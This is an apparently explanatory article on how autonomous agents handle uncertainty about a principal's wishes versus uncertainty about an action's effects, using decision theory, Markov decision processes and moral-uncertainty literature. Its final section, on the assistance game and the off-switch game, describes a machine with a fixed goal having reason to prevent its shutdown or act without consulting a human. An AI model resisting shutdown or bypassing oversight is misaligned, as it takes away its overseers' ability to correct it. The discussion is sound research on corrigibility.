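# Value uncertainty and consequence uncertainty in autonomous decision-making

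## Not knowing what an action will do and not knowing whether it is wanted

An autonomous agent is a person or a machine that chooses and carries out actions for someone else without seeking approval at every step. Examples include a solicitor settling an estate and a program that books travel, trades shares or tidies a company's servers. The person or organisation the agent acts for is the principal. An agent can act badly because it doesn't know what its action will cause, or because it knows exactly what the action will cause but not whether the principal wants that. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much this difference matters. Some consider it only a formal distinction. Others think it determines when an agent should test its work, when it should ask, and whether it has any reason to let a human stop it.

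### Expected utility and the value of information

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. An action is an option open to the agent, and an outcome is its result. The outcome also depends partly on the state of nature, which is how facts outside the agent's control turn out. In *Decision Theory* (1994), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 15 whatever the weather, since its owner stays dry but carries a heavier suitcase. Leaving it at home is worth 18 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person whose interests count. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a state of nature is.

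The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. If the probability of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than the 15 from taking it. If the probability is 0.5, the expected utility of leaving it at home drops to 9, so taking it is better.

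The value of information is how much expected utility rises if the agent learns something before it chooses. In the umbrella example, with a 0.1 chance of rain, someone who hears a perfect forecast first will carry the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an average utility of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.7. The best choice without the forecast has an expected utility of 16.2, so the forecast is worth 17.7 − 16.2 = 1.5. Information that could not change the choice is worth nothing.

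Calculating expected utility requires two separate inputs, probabilities and utilities, and classical decision theory deals mostly with the probabilities. Hansson describes the theory as assuming that a standard of value is already available, and leaves the choice of that standard to moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* takes "value" to mean value according to the agent who is choosing. That is reasonable for someone choosing for themselves, but much less so for an agent acting for somebody else, because that agent combines its own probabilities with the principal's utilities.

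An agent has value uncertainty when it does not know how good or bad a given outcome is for the principal, and consequence uncertainty when it does not know which outcome an action will bring about.

### A storage example

Suppose an agent manages a principal's computer storage, which is nearly full. It could run a script that deletes a folder of old files. A successful clear-out is worth +10 to the principal, a bad loss is worth −30, and doing nothing is worth 0.

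In case V (for values), the agent knows that the script will delete the folder and change nothing else. It does not know how much the principal values the files. There is a 20% chance that the principal treasures them, in which case deleting them would be a serious loss.

In case C (for consequences), the agent knows that the principal wants the folder deleted and the backups of everything else kept. But there is a 20% chance that the script also destroys those backups.

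Deleting at once has the same expected utility in both cases:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = +2

An agent that compared only deleting with doing nothing would delete in both cases, so the distinction would not affect its choice. The distinction matters once the agent can gather information first. Suppose it can ask the principal a question, which reduces the value of the outcome by 1 because it interrupts them. Suppose it can also do a dry run, in which the script lists what it would delete without deleting anything, and that this also reduces the value by 1.

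If the agent asks in case V, the principal says "go ahead" 80% of the time, and the agent deletes the files and gains 10. The other 20% of the time the principal objects, and the agent leaves the files alone and gets 0 instead of −30. After subtracting 1 for asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7. A dry run in case V only confirms what the agent already knew about the script. The agent still deletes the files, with a 20% chance of losing 30, so the expected value after subtracting 1 for the dry run is 2 − 1 = 1. In case C the values are reversed. A dry run reveals a faulty script in time and has an expected value of 7, while asking the principal only confirms wishes the agent already knew and has an expected value of 1.

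| What the agent does | Case V: wishes unknown | Case C: effect unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes at once | 2 | 2 |
| Asks the principal, then decides | 7 | 1 |
| Makes a dry run, then decides | 1 | 7 |

Before subtracting the cost of checking, the right check is worth 6 and the wrong one is worth 0. The wrong check may also do harm that this calculation leaves out, because anyone who later reads the log will see that the agent checked and may be falsely reassured.

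These results depend little on the 20% figure. If p is the chance of a bad loss, deleting at once is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p, or 10 − 40p, which is above zero only when p is below 25%. Below that threshold, the right check adds 30p because it prevents the losses. Above it, a cautious agent would have done nothing without the check, so the check adds 10 × (1 − p) by allowing the deletions that would go well. The gain peaks at 7.5 when p is 25%, where deleting and doing nothing have the same expected value. If checking reduces the payoff by 1, the right check is still worthwhile whenever p is between about 3% and 90%. The range is this wide partly because the example assumes that the principal always answers truthfully and the dry run never misses anything.

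Real agents often have both doubts at once. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of proving justified, and the loss is 30 whether one thing goes wrong or both. Deleting immediately then has an expected value of 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × (−30) = −4.4, so an agent that cannot check should do nothing. Making either check alone raises the expected value to 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, only slightly better than doing nothing. Asking first, and making the dry run only if the principal agrees, raises it to 0.8 × 7 − 1 = 4.6.

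### Earlier statements of the distinction

Planners distinguished these two kinds of uncertainty long before anyone applied the distinction to software. In the 1960s and 1970s, John Friend and Allen Hickling developed the Strategic Choice Approach, a method for groups making public policy. According to Hobbs (2023), the method sorts a group's doubts by what would settle them. Doubts about guiding values need a political response that clarifies objectives, while doubts about evidence need deeper investigation, which is mostly technical work. The method also includes a third kind, doubts about decisions on related agendas, which need wider collaboration.

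A fuller philosophical statement came from Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, which deals with decisions too murky for mathematical decision theory and takes its illustrations from environmental policy. Hansson separates four components of great uncertainty:

- Uncertainty of demarcation: the decision-maker has no settled list of options. The storage agent may not have thought of compressing the files or renting more space.
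- Uncertainty of consequences: the decision-maker does not know what at least some of the options would lead to. This is case C.
- Uncertainty of reliance: the decision-maker cannot tell whether to trust information from others, such as experts. The script's documentation may be out of date, or the colleague who called the folder rubbish may have been guessing.
- Uncertainty of values: the values that bear on the decision are not precise enough to settle it. This is case V.

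Two of the four kinds of uncertainty are the subject here, but the other two also affect them. Reliance matters most, because an agent that asks or tests has to trust the answer, and the figure of 7 in the storage example assumes that it can. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler have since proposed a more detailed classification.

### Two other distinctions that cut across this one

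Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot. Hansson extends this distinction into a scale that runs from certainty, through risk (complete knowledge of the probabilities) and uncertainty (partial knowledge), to ignorance (none). An agent can know a probability well or poorly whether it concerns what the principal wants or what an action will do. If an agent has asked the same principal about 500 similar folders and heard "keep it" 100 times, it has good evidence for a 20% chance that the principal wants the next one kept. If it is considering a script that nobody has ever run, it may also put the chance of damage at 20%, but that figure is a guess. With a well-tested script and a principal it has never met, the agent would have good evidence about consequences and would be guessing about values.

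Outside textbooks, good probabilities are scarce for both consequences and values. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that the only clear cases of known probabilities involve things like fair dice and coins, and that people who speak of deciding "under risk" have usually chosen to simplify. The 20% in the storage example is such a simplification. In "value uncertainty" and "consequence uncertainty", the word "uncertainty" covers the whole range, including cases where the probabilities are known.

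The other distinction, between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, causes more trouble. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data would remove it and "aleatoric" if nothing would, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Some writers use these labels for the two kinds of ignorance. *Clarify the User or Verify the World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents built on language models (the software behind chatbots), calls doubt about the user's goal "aleatoric" and doubt about the outside world "epistemic". It presents these as working labels for where an answer can be found, and its system removes the "aleatoric" doubt by asking the user, which would be impossible if the doubt were aleatoric in the textbook sense.

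Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows why the labels are applied inconsistently. Suppose a hidden coin has already landed heads or tails, and observations can be made in two places. In the first, every observation is random noise unrelated to the coin. In the second, a single observation shows how the coin landed. Someone who samples only in the first place can collect a million observations and be no less unsure. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic on the usual mathematical measure, but irreducible on the usual definition, which is based on more data from the same source. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the uncertainty together with the means available for gathering data. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, finds similar disagreement over "irreducible", since some researchers count an error as irreducible if no model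 of the chosen type could avoid it, and others say that a better type of model would.

Young's point also applies to the storage agent. In case V, a thousand dry runs would not change the 20%, but asking the principal one question would resolve it. Neither kind of ignorance can always be removed. The principal may have died, or may be out of reach until after the disk fills up. A disk may fail at random during a deletion, and the agent cannot learn from dry runs when that will happen.

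### Whose uncertainty

In the storage example, the agent is uncertain, and both terms refer to the agent's uncertainty unless otherwise qualified. Some developers now have agents report this uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that have a language model score, before each action, how likely the user is to have an unstated preference.

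The principal may also be unsure. *Value Uncertainty and Value Instability* argues that people can agree on all the known facts and still be uncertain about their own goals and values. If the agent asks such a principal what they want, it may not get an answer, because there isn't one yet. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, observes that "uncertain" can mean unknown or undecided, and that the same matter can be unknown to one person and undecided for another. For example, a student may not know their grade because the teacher has not decided it. An agent that wonders whether the principal wants to keep some old photographs may be in the student's position. Its question then asks the principal to make a decision, which can take longer than the example's cost of 1 allows, and the answer may later change.

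A third party, the designer, must build the agent before most decisions come up. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* says that the designer must specify trade-offs between outcomes, such as how many good results would justify an occasional disaster. Designers often do this for principals they will never meet. They may be unsure of the numbers they choose, but the finished agent treats those numbers as certain. An agent can therefore have no value uncertainty and still be wrong about what its principal values.

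### The same two places in a formal model

Computer scientists usually model these problems as a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices. The process has a set of states and a set of actions. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected total reward.

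The transition model describes consequences, and the reward function describes values. In case V, the agent knows the transition model but is unsure whether the correct reward function assigns +10 or −30 to the state "folder gone". In case C, it knows the reward function but is unsure whether the correct transition model is the one for a sound script or the one for a faulty script. It can find out with a dry run. If the script instead wiped the backups at random on one run in five, the agent could know the transition model perfectly and still face a 20% chance of disaster, and a clean dry run would not show whether the next run would be safe. Consequence uncertainty covers both situations. The standard model does not represent uncertainty about values, because the agent takes the reward function as a fixed set of numbers. A designer who wants an agent to be unsure of what its principal wants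 has to add that uncertainty deliberately.

### Five views

Some people treat uncertainty about effects and uncertainty about wishes as one kind, because a full enough description of the world includes what the principal wants, so a single set of probabilities can cover both. Others treat uncertainty about wishes as special, because an agent unsure of what its principal wants has a reason to let the principal overrule it or switch it off. Critics of this second view argue that oversight is useful only when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, whether about wishes or effects. Builders of language-model agents tend to choose between asking the principal and testing in the world, depending on which can answer the question. When neither will help, some recommend limiting the harm that a mistake of either kind could do.

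## The view that both are one kind of uncertainty

Bayesians represent every doubt as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. They treat the storage agent's doubts about its principal's wishes and the script's effects as alike, because both questions have true answers. The agent can therefore assign probabilities to a single list of possible worlds that covers both, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

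### One distribution over wishes and effects

Each entry in the list pairs a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, with a state of nature s. Let P(u, s) be the probability that both are the true ones. Together these probabilities form a joint probability distribution. If action a leads to outcome o(a, s) in state s, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(u, s) × u(o(a, s))

where the sum runs over every pair. The formula handles ignorance of u exactly as it handles ignorance of s.

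A joint distribution also holds information that two separate probabilities leave out. When the storage agent had both doubts at once, each with a 20% chance of proving justified, deleting immediately was worth −4.4 only because the doubts were independent. If the principal had made the backups depend on this folder if and only if its files mattered, either both doubts would be justified or neither would, so the chance of a loss would be only 20% and deleting would be worth +2. If the doubts could never both be justified, the chance of a loss would be 40% and deleting would be worth −6.

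Correlation also changes which checks are useful. When the two problems always occur together, a dry run that shows the backups disappearing also shows that the principal values the files highly, so the dry run has a net value of 7, the same as asking. A Bayesian would conclude that the agent should work out what each observation would reveal, without first classifying its uncertainty as being about values or consequences.

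*Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky's article on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), describes an agent of this sort. Its "uncertain utility function" takes different values in different possible worlds. In Yudkowsky's deliberately odd example, eating cake is worth 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald, so the agent has a reason to study political history. Yudkowsky adds the condition that some conceivable observation must be able to settle the question. If the true utility function depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed, the agent will act from then on as if it had one fixed utility function.

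Moral philosophers have a close relative of this model. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask what people should do when they know the relevant facts but not which moral theory is right. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to a given theory. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average across theories, weighted by how likely the person thinks each theory is to be true:

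EC(a) = Σ P(T) × c(a, T)

Here P(T) is the probability of theory T, and c(a, T) is the choiceworthiness of option a if T is true.

They argue for the rule with a pair of cases about a doctor called Susan. In one, adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson, her patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Drug A cures the first condition and kills a patient with the second, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost cures either. Susan should give drug B, although she knows that another drug would be better.

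In the other case, Susan has one vial of medicine for two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the woman produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100 for the chimpanzee, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan knows all this, but she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all, and she thinks the two equally likely. Giving everything to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting the vial has 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. Splitting is slightly wrong on both moral views, but giving everything to one patient risks a serious wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if it would be reckless for Susan to gamble in the first case, it would be reckless in this one too.

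A more general argument appeals to simplicity. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so anyone who wants a special one for morality needs to explain why. The philosopher Luca Zanetti objects that risk analysts do often treat epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently. He also discusses an argument based on cases where people can't tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone hesitating over a lobster dinner may not know whether they are unsure of the facts about lobsters or of their moral views about animals, and it would be strange if they had to find out before they could choose. Zanetti replies that a person torn between moral theories must know what those theories are, and so should be able to tell how much of their uncertainty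 is moral.

The Bayesian case is stronger for an agent acting for a principal than it is in ethics. Whether a person wants to keep some old files is usually an ordinary fact about that person, and the agent can look for evidence of it, whereas philosophers have long disputed whether moral facts exist.

### Where the mathematics treats them differently

The same rule covers uncertainty about values and uncertainty about consequences, but the two enter the calculation in different places. In one common situation, an agent can ignore its uncertainty about values.

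The reason lies in how a policy earns its reward in a Markov decision process. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use a quantity called the occupancy frequency. For each state s and action a, f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy leads the agent to take a in s, with later visits counting for less. If r(s, a) is the reward for each such visit, the value of the policy is

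V = Σ r(s, a) × f(s, a)

The occupancy frequencies depend on the policy and the transition model. They don't depend on the rewards. If the agent knows the transition model, then f is a fixed set of numbers for each policy, and only r is uncertain. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a fixed number can move outside an average, so

E[V] = E[Σ r(s, a) × f(s, a)] = Σ E[r(s, a)] × f(s, a)

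The right-hand side is the value the policy would have if the rewards were certain to equal their means. Since this holds for every policy, the policy that is best for the mean rewards is also best for the uncertain ones. An agent that knows the dynamics and can learn nothing more about the rewards therefore loses nothing by treating them as equal to their means. Yudkowsky's agent with the destroyed box is in this position.

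The derivation fails if the agent can learn about the rewards before it acts, because its policy can then respond to what it learns, and f will differ from one possible reward function to another. In case V, the mean reward for deleting the folder is +2. If asking is impossible, an agent that is certain deletion is worth +2 and an agent that is unsure whether it is worth +10 or −30 will both delete at once. If asking is possible, it is worthwhile only for the unsure agent. A designer who simplifies the program by using the average reward therefore removes that agent's reason to ask.

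An uncertain transition model has no such shortcut, even when nobody can learn anything before choosing a policy. Suppose a corridor has two doors, and every door opens with the same unknown probability p, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Either both doors open or neither does, so the chance of getting through is 1/2. The mean of p is also 1/2, but an agent that treats each door as having a 1/2 chance of opening will calculate 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance of passing both doors is p², and the average of a square is generally larger than the square of the average:

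E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

where Var(p), the variance, measures how widely p is spread around its mean.

This mistake can change a decision. If a prize worth 10 lies behind the second door and the agent must give up 3 to try for it, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. An agent using the mean calculates 0.25 × 10 − 3 = −0.5 and does not try. The error can also make an agent too willing to act. If the doors are alternative exits and the agent needs only one to open, its true chance of getting out is 1/2, but using the mean gives 3/4.

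The same thing happens in longer problems. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the transition probabilities under a policy as a matrix L, a table with the chance of moving from each state to every other. The chances of being in each state after t steps come from multiplying L by itself t times. If r is the list of rewards for the states and γ is a discount factor below 1, the value of the policy from each starting state is

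v = r + γLr + γ²L²r + γ³L³r + …

Each term contains r only once, but L is multiplied by itself from the third term on. Averaging over r therefore introduces no error when L is known, but averaging over L usually does.

The storage agent would make the two-door mistake if it ran its script on ten folders and gave each run a separate 20% chance of going wrong. It would then put the chance that all ten runs go well at 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. In case C, the chance is still 80%, because a faulty script destroys backups every time.

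The Bayesian can answer that the joint distribution gives the right result in every one of these cases. An agent that keeps both possible values of p finds the correct 1/2 for the doors, just as an agent that keeps both reward functions recognizes the value of asking. Only the shortcut treats values and consequences differently, and even then not always. It fails for the doors because the same unknown probability is used twice. If each door had its own independent probability, the means would give the right answer. The shortcut can also fail for rewards if they are correlated with an uncertain transition model, as in the example of the files and the backups.

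### When the agent wants a guarantee

The principal may not want to judge a policy by its expected value alone, because a policy with a high expected value can still do badly in the actual world. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, measured how unreliable estimates of a policy's value can be, using the purchase records of 1.7 million customers of a women's clothing retailer that had to decide which customers to send catalogues to. He drew 250 samples of 657,000 observations and estimated the value of a mailing policy from each. Even with samples this large, the estimates had a standard deviation of $2. Optimising adds a further bias, because the policy that looks best on a sample is often one whose value the sample overstates by chance.

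Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study an agent that looks for a guarantee instead. It chooses a policy and a number g, and makes g as large as possible while keeping

P(V ≥ g) ≥ ρ

where ρ is the confidence the principal asks for, such as 90%. The probability ranges over the possible models. V is already an average over the luck of events within one model, so the guarantee protects against having the wrong model and leaves ordinary bad luck in place.

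In the storage example, deleting at once goes well 80% of the time. If the agent requires 75% confidence, deleting guarantees +10, so the agent deletes. If it requires 90% confidence, deleting guarantees only −30, so the agent does nothing, which guarantees 0. These choices are the same in case V and case C, and in both the agent no longer decides by the mean reward of +2.

Finding the best guarantee is much harder than finding the best average. It is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in a practical amount of time. Mannor notes that it stays NP-hard even when the agent knows all the transitions and only the rewards are uncertain. Oh and Kim report the same difficulty for another cautious rule, which minimises the most a policy could fall short of the best policy for the true rewards.

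There are manageable special cases, and they differ for the two kinds of uncertainty. For rewards, the convenient assumption is that they follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. The agent therefore only has to maximise

mean of V − z × standard deviation of V

where z grows with the confidence required and is about 1.28 for 90%. This is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Suppose one policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The first is better on average. At 90% confidence it guarantees only −2.8, and the second guarantees about 5.4.

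For transitions, the convenient assumption is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to turn counts of past events into beliefs about a set of probabilities. Because the distributions are independent, evidence about one action doesn't change beliefs about another. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes this case as efficiently solvable. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the solution is approximate, with an error that shrinks as observations accumulate. In 2007, Mannor put the practical limit at about 1,000 states. The independence assumption would exclude the two doors, which share a single unknown probability. Seeking a guarantee at 100% confidence is the same as planning for the worst case.

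### Whether doubts about value are doubts about facts

All of this assumes that every doubt about value is a doubt about some fact and that the agent can give it a probability. Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler dispute that a single probability function can capture everything a decision-maker is unsure of. They classify uncertainty by its nature, its object and its severity. Its nature may be modal (what is possible), empirical (what is the case) or normative (what is desirable). Its object may be the actual world or a world that would exist if things were different. Its severity runs from certainty to ignorance, much as on Hansson's scale, and depends on how precisely the agent can judge.

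Four forms matter most for decisions:

| Form | What the agent does not know | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Which state of the world is the actual one | Whether the disk is already failing |
| Option uncertainty | What an action would lead to in a given state | What the script would do |
| Ethical uncertainty | How much a consequence is worth | Whether the files matter |
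| State space uncertainty | Which states are possible at all | Whether some program nobody has thought of needs the folder |

Consequence uncertainty includes state and option uncertainty. "Ethical" covers anything that matters to the decision-maker, so value uncertainty falls under it.

Bradley and Drechsler accept that an agent can often convert one form of uncertainty into another, but they object that the conversion makes the uncertainty more severe. They compare it to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

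Someone choosing between two sports cars may be unsure how fast and how safe each one is, and a better description of the cars would settle that. Even if they know every specification, they may still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Bradley and Drechsler describe several accounts of this second doubt. A subjectivist thinks that a person's preferences determine value, so no doubt can remain once the facts about the cars are known. A cognitivist believes there are objective facts about what is better, and treats the doubt as uncertainty about those facts. On an intermediate account, the doubt is about people's tastes, which are facts about them. On the last account, a person can know every fact and still be unsure how good something is.

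Bradley and Drechsler don't choose between the cognitivist account and the view that value uncertainty is irreducible, but they argue that each has a drawback. A cognitivist has to assign probabilities to claims such as "it is better to help a friend than to advance one's own career", which are much harder to settle than factual claims about cars. Someone who thinks value uncertainty is irreducible can avoid those probabilities, but may need a set of utility functions instead of one, and then a rule for making decisions with that set. Bradley and Drechsler suggest using the average, the minimum or a weighted mix of the highest and lowest utilities, and leave open which of these to use.

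The philosopher David Lewis had earlier attacked the simplest way of turning values into beliefs, which says that the value an agent assigns to an act is just the probability it assigns to the act being good. Learning that one will perform an act shouldn't change the probability that the act is good. But suppose the agent has learned that either the act isn't good or the agent won't perform it. If the agent then learns that it will perform the act, it must conclude that the act isn't good, so the probability does change. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves, and Bradley and Drechsler think it doesn't show whether the subjectivist or the cognitivist is right.

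Consequence uncertainty can also be redescribed as value uncertainty, and this can mislead an agent. In case C, the storage agent could describe the outcome of its action as "the script has run". That outcome is certain, so the agent is now unsure only whether it is worth +10 or −30, which looks like value uncertainty. The expected utility of deleting is still +2, but the principal can't say whether they want the script to have run without knowing what it does. An agent that asked them because its doubt was now labelled "value" would get no useful answer. A Bayesian could prevent this by recording in the model what each check would reveal, but someone has to supply that information.

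The extra severity matters because many people don't treat a vague doubt as if it were a precise probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that it is less likely. Bayesians usually regard this as a mistake. Bradley and Drechsler think it can be reasonable, because the evidence doesn't support a precise probability for black.

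The intermediate account usually fits an agent with a principal, so the Bayesian treatment works when the principal has a definite preference and the agent has some evidence of it. It works less well when the preference doesn't exist yet. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of someone choosing between learning the violin and learning to fence, whose tastes will partly depend on the choice. An agent making that choice for its principal has no existing preference to estimate.

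### No common scale

Averaging over utility functions requires them to share a unit. Utilities normally have no natural unit or zero point, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a positive constant leaves its ranking of options and gambles unchanged, but it can change the result when that theory is averaged with another.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away and is unsure between two moral theories. An impartial theory, which has a probability of 0.4, assigns a choiceworthiness of 1,000 to donating to a malaria charity and 10 to giving to close relatives. A theory that favours family, which has a probability of 0.6, assigns them 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. Dividing the impartial theory's figures by 1,000 doesn't change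 what that theory recommends, but it reduces the charity's total to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 40 = 24.4 and the relatives' to about 36, so the money goes to the relatives. The theories themselves don't determine which scale to use. Makins also describes a deeper difficulty: "choiceworthy" may have such different meanings in two theories that their figures can't sensibly be converted to a common scale.

Even with a common scale, one extreme theory can determine which option the rule recommends. In Zanetti's example, someone has a combined confidence of 99% in two theories that give option C a value of 100 and option A a value of 0. A third theory, with a probability of 1%, gives A a value of 9,999. A's expected choiceworthiness is 99.99 and C's is 99, so the rule recommends A.

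MacAskill and colleagues recommend their rule only where the theories are comparable and provide meaningful numbers. Where theories provide numbers but no common scale, they adjust each theory so that its values have the same variance across the options. Where theories provide only rankings, they treat the theories like voters in an election. Zanetti notes that the scales can be adjusted in other ways, such as giving every theory the same highest and lowest values, and that a person may not know which to use. He suggests favouring options that do reasonably well under several methods. Makins would measure options by the agent's own desires. The agent asks how much it would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives that option.

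An agent with one human principal can do something similar. The +10 and −30 in case V come from two hypotheses about the principal, but the agent could express both as the amount the principal would pay to have the space or get the files back. An agent that serves an organisation has a harder task, since an amount that is trivial to one member may be a serious loss to another.

### Whether moral ignorance excuses or guides

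Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true and on the person's doubts about ordinary facts, but not on the person's moral doubts.

Harman argues partly from blame. A nurse who gives a lethal dose because someone mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who gives it knowingly, sincerely believing that old people's lives don't matter, does not. Harman reasons that if moral ignorance doesn't excuse, the probabilities a person assigns to moral claims have no bearing on what they ought to do.

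Weatherson objects to the motive that hedging between moral theories seems to require. Good people care about keeping promises and helping those in need, whereas someone who hedges apparently cares about "doing the right thing" in the abstract, which Weatherson calls a fetish. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps his friend escape from slavery out of compassion, even though he believes that doing so is wrong. Most readers admire him more than they would if he had followed his mistaken conscience.

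MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care about acting rightly as well as about promises and suffering, and that someone who didn't care about acting rightly would have no reason to change on discovering a moral mistake. They also distinguish judging people by whether their actions fit their moral beliefs from judging them by whether they respond to what really matters. Huckleberry Finn does badly by the first standard and well by the second. A similar distinction answers the argument from blame, because one can blame the second nurse and still think that a person who is honestly unsure needs some way to choose.

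Their most telling reply is that a view on which Susan's doubts are irrelevant can't explain why it seems plainly sensible for her to pay for moral information. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long reflection, that explained how much a chimpanzee's welfare counts. She would do best to keep the $5 and give the whole vial to the woman if only human welfare matters, or to the chimpanzee if its welfare counts equally. Buying the letter is therefore never the best option, whichever theory is true. But if the letter settled the question, her average result would rise from 73.5 to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75.

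It may also be difficult to exclude moral doubts but not factual ones when judging what someone ought to do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls people who try to do so "Excluders". Suppose someone is sure that a wise judge will reach the morally right verdict but doesn't know which verdict is right. Their doubt about what the judge will do is factual, but it comes entirely from a moral doubt. Robinson argues that existing objections based on such cases don't refute the Excluders.

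The dispute matters less for agents acting on someone's behalf. A solicitor who doesn't know whether a client wants to sell the family house is missing a fact about the client, and Weatherson and Harman allow that ignorance of facts can affect what someone ought to do. Their objection applies when the solicitor knows what the client wants but doubts whether doing it would be right.

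## The view that uncertainty about values gives an agent reason to accept oversight

If an agent's uncertain rewards are replaced with their averages, it no longer has a reason to ask what its principal wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues have based a theory of safe machines on this point. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal if it is off. But if a machine aims at whatever its principal wants and is unsure what that is, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. Russell and his colleagues conclude that designers should deliberately make machines uncertain about values.

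### The assistance game

Their general model is the assistance game, which earlier papers call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a Markov decision process with two players and a reward function that contains unknown parameters, written θ. The game starts with a random draw of θ and of the first state. At each step the human takes an action h, the machine takes an action m, both receive the reward R(s, h, m; θ), and the environment moves to a new state. The human can act in the light of θ. The machine has only the history of states and actions to go on. Both try to maximise

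J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(s, h, m; θ)]

where the sum runs over the steps t, and the discount factor γ, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The machine's value uncertainty is its uncertainty about θ. The machine may still know the transition model perfectly, as the storage agent in case V does. It learns about θ by watching the human, so the human's actions both earn reward and provide information about θ.

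Russell illustrates this in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). A human values a paperclip at $0.49 and a staple at $0.51, while the machine assigns equal probability to every split of a dollar between the two. The human moves first and can make two paperclips ($0.98), one of each ($1.00) or two staples ($1.02). The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, the option with the highest immediate value, the machine infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the machine infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The human therefore does best by making one of each, which is worth two cents less at first but teaches the machine that the two values are close.

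### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question of oversight to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a probability distribution over its possible values. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
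- Propose the action and wait. The human either lets the robot go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human is rational and informed, and so allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so the same is true of the averages:

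E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

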